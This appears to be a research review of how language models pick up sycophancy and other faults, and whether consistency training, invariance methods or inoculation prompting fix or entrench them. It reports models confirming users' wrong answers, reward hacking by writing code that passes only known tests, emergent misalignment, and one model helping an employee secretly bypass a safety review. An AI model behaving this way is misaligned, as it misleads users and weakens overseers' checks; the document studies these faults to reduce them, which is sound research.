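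In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. The code named its two parameters "max" and "min", although it didn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. After the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30 responses. In another case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline. The phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" caused this, since the story stayed a comedy when the phrase was changed to "I love being accepted". People would be unlikely to include either of these on a list of cues.

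An investigation costs about one to two dollars, or less than a tenth of that with a cheaper model as the investigator. Karvonen and colleagues do not treat the explanations as established, since many are probably incomplete or partly wrong, but the measured effect of each edit does not depend on the explanation. Some effects have no apparent cause, such as when small changes to a prompt change a character's name from Sarah to Anna. They filter such cases out of their evaluation data.

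Related searches have narrower aims. *BiasScope* (2026) looks for unknown biases in language models that judge other models' answers. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) works in the opposite direction from CHIVE, since a person describes a behaviour and a trained agent looks for prompts that produce it.

Consistency training needs pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, and the first two searches already produce them. Neither paper uses the pairs to make a model ignore what the search found, though Karvonen and colleagues did train models to predict whether an edit would change their behaviour. Before training on such pairs, a person would have to decide which differences the model should ignore. "Hooked" suggests an addiction, so a darker story may be a fair reading of the request. CHIVE also found that one model was willing to help an employee secretly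 bypass a safety review because a line in the developer's instructions told it to be "direct, honest, and bold". Training the model to ignore that line would remove the bad behaviour, but the developer presumably wanted the model to follow it in other conversations.

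## Does nuisance discovery carry over to framing and values?

Each of the four approaches to finding nuisance features has a counterpart for framing, but each needs a source of correct labels. When people ask a language model for answers or advice, the label may be a verified answer or merely the answer people preferred, and this choice can reverse what a method discovers.

### The four approaches applied to framing

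Invariant risk minimization (IRM) would use groups of users with opposing views as environments. Suppose 90% of users in one group believe the correct answer to a question, but only 10% in the other do. If the label is the correct answer, a model that repeats the user's opinion is right 90% of the time in the first group and 10% in the second, so IRM's penalty discourages repeating it.

Now suppose the label is the user's approval, and users approve of 80% of answers that match their opinion and 20% of those that don't. Answering P wins approval 74% of the time in the group that mostly believes P and 26% of the time in the other group. Agreeing with the user wins approval 80% of the time in both. Agreement is now the stable feature, so training with IRM would make the model sycophantic.

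*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) comes close to the version of this problem in which questions have correct answers. It uses reinforcement learning on questions that contain a cue, such as a claim about what most people chose, which is equally likely to support a right or a wrong answer. The reward penalizes following the cue but gives no bonus for agreeing with it. Qwen3-4B became more accurate and harder to mislead, and it still did well when the cue was right. Training only on claims about the majority also helped it resist appeals to authority. However, the even split between right and wrong cues makes a cue uninformative only when there are two options. With four, following a cue that is right half the time is twice as accurate as guessing at random.

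Environment inference would start from a model's sycophantic errors, in which it repeats a user's mistake. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) identified such errors using film reviews labeled positive or negative. It excluded reviews that the model misclassified when the user gave no opinion, then counted an answer as sycophantic only if the user and the model were both wrong. Without the labels, nobody could have distinguished answers influenced by the user's opinion from answers that happened to match it.

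Learned augmentation would search for rewordings that leave the answer unchanged. A paraphrase keeps the label of the original question, so this approach needs no new answers, only a check that the meaning is the same, for which Pres and colleagues suggest using a language model. However, if people in the training data rewarded agreement, deleting the user's opinion makes their approval harder to predict, so the search would not select that edit, just as it would not select recolouring the digits in Coloured MNIST.

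Counterfactual generation would edit one part of what users say about themselves. One prompt in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* comes from a 67-year-old professor with a doctorate in linguistics who thinks "this movie rocks!" is negative. An editor could change the age, the doctorate or the opinion, and the correct answer would still be "positive".

Many requests have no agreed answer. For personal conflicts, *SyPS* uses an online community's verdict as the label. In cases where the community blamed the writer, it counts a model as sycophantic if the model says the writer was not at fault. This makes a test possible, but another community might have reached a different verdict. *SyPS* also asks models whether they agree with personal statements, such as one from someone who feels taken for granted. It counts agreement as sycophantic because the statement rests on assumptions,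 although the writer may be right.

Paraphrases and edited statements still work in such cases, because they only require two answers to match. They can show that a framing changes the answer, but not which answer is better. Whether the answers should match can also be debatable. The validation-seeking version of the *SyPS* prompt includes "I really need reassurance that I am right about this", which could make it the same question in an anxious tone or a request for comfort.

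### Users who are always right

A dataset about greatest common divisors shows how a model can learn sycophancy from data that contain none. The greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both. For 48 and 18, dividing 48 by 18 leaves a remainder of 12, and dividing 18 by 12 leaves 6. Since 6 divides 12 exactly, the answer is 6.

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Generalization*, trained a small Gemma model on such problems. Some users ask for the answer, while others propose one and ask for confirmation. In the training data, the proposed answers are always correct, so at least two rules fit the confirmation requests.

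| Rule | User proposes 6 (as in training) | User proposes 8 (only at test) |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate, then compare | Confirm | Correct the user |
| Confirm whatever the user proposes | Confirm | Confirm |

The plain problems don't determine which behavior a model learns either, because it could calculate when nobody proposes an answer and confirm the proposed answer when somebody does. Training improved the model's mathematics but also made it more likely to confirm wrong answers. It became more likely to do so on other mathematical questions too and, to a lesser extent, on questions about capital cities and medical advice. Azarbal and colleagues counted only questions that the model answered correctly when asked directly, so ignorance does not explain the result.

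The ambiguity is worse than the one in Lin and colleagues' impossibility theorem. In Coloured MNIST, shape and colour point to different labels in about a third of the images, and a record of the environments makes it possible to tell which one is stable. In the GCD data, "confirm" and "calculate" never conflict when a user proposes an answer, because the user is always right. Grouping users by date, place or opinion would not change that. IRM's penalty would be zero for both rules, and a reference model that had learned either one would make no mistakes to sort by. Only examples in which the user is wrong can separate the rules, and someone has to add them along with the correct answers, which for divisors can be calculated.

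Even then, the new examples may not rule out the unwanted behavior. Azarbal and colleagues tried adding corrections on various subjects, such as an assistant rejecting a wrong capital city, but only corrections about divisors prevented sycophancy about divisors. A model can fit a dataset with added corrections about capitals by correcting people on capitals while still confirming whatever they say about divisors. The results varied widely between training runs, but mixing in good examples was not enough in either setting they studied. Penalizing the model for departing from the original model's responses to those examples worked better. This penalty adds a different kind of outside information, because the original model had not yet learned the bad habit.

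*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) supplies the missing information through an instruction that is added to the training prompts and left out at test time. Most instructions asserting that the user was correct reduced later sycophancy, both on divisor problems and on other tasks. This is probably because the instruction already accounts for the model confirming the user's answers during training, so there is less pressure to learn a general habit of agreeing. Instructions to praise the user did not reduce agreement with wrong answers, and "Answer in English" did little. Someone therefore had to know that the problem was deference to the user's answer before writing the instruction.

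### Consistency training on flawed models

Consistency training uses a model's own responses as targets, which is risky if the model already has a fault. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, David Africa and Arathi Mani tested this on 108 deliberately flawed models, built from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each had one of four faults:

- **Sycophancy**, learned from a subset of the GCD data in which users are always right.
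- **Reward hacking**, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is graded, such as writing code that only passes the known tests.
- **Emergent misalignment**, in which narrow training, here on risky financial advice, leads to harmful behaviour in general.
- **A spurious correlation** in restaurant reviews, where every positive review mentions "ambiance" and no negative one does.

They applied seven methods. One of them, BCT, matches a model's responses, and another, ACT, matches its internal activations. In the other five, the model writes its own new training answers, for example by keeping the answer it is most confident in or by revising a draft. The table shows the average change in how often each fault appeared.

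| Change in the fault (percentage points) | Five self-labeling methods | ACT | BCT | Runs in which the fault decreased, all methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −9.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 | 63% |
| Emergent misalignment | −1.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 | 72% |
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 | 50% |
| Sycophancy | +4.2 | +18.8 | +10.0 | 25% |

The figures for ACT and BCT should be read with caution. The models averaged 28% and 26% on MMLU after these two methods, close to the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 52% or 53% after the other five. A model that has lost so much ability may stop exploiting graders for reasons unrelated to consistency.

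The self-labeling methods did little about the spurious correlation, which makes sense given how they work. Sampling several answers about the same review, or asking for the answer in a different format, leaves the word "ambiance" in the review, so nothing in the training discourages the model from using it.

The increase in sycophancy depends on the starting model. The self-labeling methods raised it by 19.8 points on average in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but hardly changed it (−0.2) in the version trained to follow instructions. Africa and Mani similarly attribute earlier findings that BCT and ACT reduce sycophancy to the starting models. Those studies began with ordinary models, whose answers to plain prompts are mostly not sycophantic, whereas Africa and Mani began with models that had already learned to agree. This explanation is less convincing for the GCD task, because their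 example of a plain prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 without proposing an answer for the model to confirm.

Model size may also matter. In the 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking did not decrease in any of ten runs and rose by 23 points on average. Africa and Mani call these results exploratory because they trained each combination only once.

### When choosing answers by score amplifies a fault

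Some self-labeling methods generate several answers to a prompt and train on the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove that this makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to have it, and that choosing from more answers makes it more common still. Choosing by score makes the fault less common if higher-scoring answers are less likely to have it, and makes no difference if the fault is equally likely at every score.

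For example, suppose half the answers to a prompt score high and half score low, and 60% of the high-scoring answers and 40% of the low-scoring ones are sycophantic. A random answer is sycophantic 50% of the time. The best of three random answers scores high unless all three score low, which has probability 1/8, so it is sycophantic with probability 0.6 × 7/8 + 0.4 × 1/8, or 57.5%.

The measured curves were mostly flat, with the fault rate varying by less than ten points between low and high scores. In a test on reward hacking, training on a single unselected answer worked about as well as choosing among up to 16. Africa and Mani therefore think most of the changes came from training on self-generated text, which as a whole differs from what the model would normally write.

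The researchers suspect that scoring and selection do contribute to sycophancy. Training models on the single most likely answer to each prompt barely changed sycophancy (−0.7 points), whereas four of the five self-labeling methods raised it by 4 to 8 points. But the two largest increases came from self-refinement, in which the model revises a draft, and self-rewarding, in which it grades its own answer. As the study describes them, neither method chooses among several answers, so the theorem about selection cannot explain those increases. Only one of the five methods differed significantly from the single-answer control in a direct comparison.

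Using a separate reward model to pick the answers gave a similar pattern. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, though the average increase was just 1.5 points.

Africa and Mani also suggest that sycophancy persists because it is uniform. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while the reward-hacking answers varied widely. "Confirm whatever the user proposes" is as consistent a rule as "calculate", so requiring consistency does not steer a model away from it.

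### Correct cues lose their influence too

Consistency training makes ordinary models less likely to follow misleading cues. Gupta and colleagues tested whether it also teaches them to recognize when a cue is right. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with four methods (BCT, ACT, attention matching and rate matching) on the same 1,213 questions. Each question came with a suggested answer, which was correct for 239 of them.

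All four methods reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much as that of wrong ones. The clearest test used questions that the models answered wrongly without a suggestion. Before training, the models followed a suggestion on more than half of these questions, whether it named the correct answer or a different wrong one. After training, they followed both kinds far less often. The drop for correct suggestions was between 2 percentage points smaller and 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones, depending on the method and model.

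Ignoring the cue minimizes all of the training objectives. It was also a sensible policy for these data, because the suggestions were right about 20% of the time, roughly as often as a random choice among four or five options.

Gupta and colleagues tried to make BCT more selective by changing its target answers. One version shifted the targets toward the suggested answer, as if the suggestion had a fixed chance of being right. Another used the true labels to correct the targets when the suggestion was right. Both preserved more of the influence of correct suggestions, but also more of that of wrong ones. A suggestion is worded the same way whether it is right or wrong, so a selective model would have to recognize the right answer when someone proposes it.

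The effect also depended on where the cue appeared. In training, the cue always came before the question, and the benefit usually shrank when the cue came after the answer options at test time. Gupta and colleagues compared cues that had been equally influential before training, and found that ACT on Llama removed 82% of the influence of wrong cues placed before the options and 17% of the influence of those placed after them. Rate matching on Llama was much less sensitive to position. Training BCT with cues in four positions made it work for cues at the end of the prompt too, but on Llama this halved the benefit for cues at the beginning.

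To see what had changed inside the models, the researchers examined a small circuit of attention heads that carries a cue from the prompt to the answer. In the trained models, resetting these heads to the values they would have without the cue corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that cues still caused, compared with at most 12% for random heads in the same layers. The trained models therefore still used the circuit, but with ACT and attention matching, most of the change was in earlier layers, which suggests that training partly reduced the signal reaching it. That could also explain why a cue in an unfamiliar position still affects the answer.

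The models were small and gave one-letter answers. The researchers recorded 27 predictions in advance, and 14 held. The prediction that every method would weaken correct cues held for both models.

### When should a model change its answer?

Whether losing correct cues is a fault depends on how one judges a change of answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue for judging it by the support available when the model answers, because the outcome isn't known then. By that standard, two equally unsupported suggestions deserve the same weight, even if one happens to be right, so losing correct cues is a fault only if a user's opinion is evidence.

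A user's opinion often is. Suppose a question has two options and a model gives A a probability of 60%. The user says B, and users are right about such questions 70% of the time, independently of the model. The probability of B is then

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.61,

so the model should switch. If it had been 95% sure of A, the probability of B would be only 11% and it should not. If users were right only half the time, their opinion should change nothing. Strict invariance is correct only in this last case.

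Shapira and colleagues found that current models weigh claims in roughly this way, but give unsupported ones too much weight. They took questions that four frontier models had answered correctly and added a claim that a wrong option was right. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it came from the user, and more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. Telling a model that only an independent grader would see the answer made little difference, so seeking the user's approval does not seem to be the main cause.

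The models that resisted users best also resisted good sources. In a broader test, half the claims supported the correct answer to a question the model had got wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78% of the time and a credible source's answer 98% of the time. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 21% and 27%. This may be because Opus 5 was more confident in its answers. But when the researchers instructed a model not to defer to users, it also followed credible sources less often, although the instructions mentioned only users. In open models, removing a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy also made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

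Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured the same trade-off with two kinds of reply. One put pressure on the model without giving a reason, either by saying "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer or by asking "Are you sure?" The other supplied a note with relevant evidence. Before further training, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 70.5% of its correct answers under pressure and corrected 60.7% of its wrong answers when shown evidence, averaged over four datasets.

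Training Llama to withstand pressure on a fact-checking dataset reduced its yielding by 32.9 percentage points, but also reduced evidence-based corrections by 53.7 points. This trade-off is common but at least partly avoidable. When Ma and colleagues trained four models on both goals together, both behaviours improved in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

They also presented the same evidence in two ways, as a reference note or as the user's own claim, beginning with "I think". All four models made fewer corrections on average when the evidence came as the user's claim. Some discount is reasonable when a model can't check what the user says, but it is harder to defend for mathematics problems, where the evidence was a worked solution. On those, Gemma 3 4B corrected 75.9% of its wrong answers after reading the note, but only 51.9% when the user offered the same solution. The solution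 is equally valid whoever presents it, so the model should ignore this framing.

Other studies reviewed by Gupta and colleagues also favour testing whether models accept good input as well as whether they resist bad input. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal found that a model trained only to resist persuasion gets worse at accepting useful persuasion. They also found that preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, can teach it when to accept. Tang and Khanna trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on a target equivalent to BCT's, and the models then agreed less with users who suggested the correct answer, so the problem is not confined to very small models. Sinha's benchmark SycoBench-600 measures both whether assistants accept valid corrections and whether they reject wrong ones.

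### Which framings may matter?

A user's stated profession, age or purpose can be evidence about the answer, a reason to treat the user differently, or neither. If a pharmacist says a dose is too high, their profession makes the claim more credible. If a ten-year-old asks how vaccines work, the explanation should be simpler, though the facts stay the same. The professor's age doesn't affect whether "this movie rocks!" is positive. A detail's role can also depend on the question, since a doctorate in linguistics is little evidence about a film review but some evidence about grammar.

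Whether a statement is evidence is partly an empirical question. A developer could measure how often people who call themselves pharmacists are right about doses, using questions with known answers, and set the weight of their claims accordingly. Such measurements can't settle whether a stated purpose entitles someone to a different response, because that depends on what the model owes the user and other people.

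One of Africa and Mani's training examples shows how easily a list of cues can determine by default what a model should ignore. In the plain prompt, a user with a small emergency fund asks whether to leave it in a savings account. The altered prompt adds that the user is willing to take significant risks for higher returns. Consistency training teaches the model to respond as if the user had not said so. That is useful if the model tends to give reckless advice at the slightest prompting. But a human adviser would ask about the user's willingness to take risks, even if the advice remained to keep the emergency fund safe.

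The case for strict invariance is strongest where treating users differently would be unfair. Pres and colleagues want models to answer a question the same way whatever they infer about a user's race, gender or social class, unless that background matters to the task. Strict invariance also protects against false claims, since anyone can claim to be a nurse and the model usually can't check. It is also easier to test, since Pres and colleagues argue that judging whether two responses are consistent is much easier than writing the right response. They also argue that consistent models would be more predictable and easier to audit.

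The main argument for selective sensitivity is that the same rule would make a model ignore a pharmacist's correction or a reader's request for simpler language. Pres and colleagues accept part of this, and list "harmful rigidity" as an open problem. Under both positions, the model should not give way when a user just repeats that the answer is wrong, without a reason or any sign of expertise. They differ over claims that carry some information but that the model cannot verify. For those, the harm a mistake would do matters as well as its probability. Believing a false claim to be a teacher does little harm if the only result is a lesson plan, but much more if it leads the model to give dangerous instructions.

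One compromise is to make the invariance conditional on users' values. Pres and colleagues propose that users who state the same values should get consistent answers, but answers may differ between users when their values call for it. For example, someone who keeps kosher should get different recipes from someone who doesn't, but both should get the same boiling point for water. Under this proposal, users supply or consent to the description of their values, and the model does not infer it from protected attributes such as race.

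This requires judging, for every kind of request, whether the groups' principles really call for different answers. Pres and colleagues think that current language models could do this. The judgement is easy in the recipe example, but much harder when a group's values come with factual beliefs, as in disputes over vaccines, where one person may see an answer as respecting the user's values and another may see the same answer as sycophancy.
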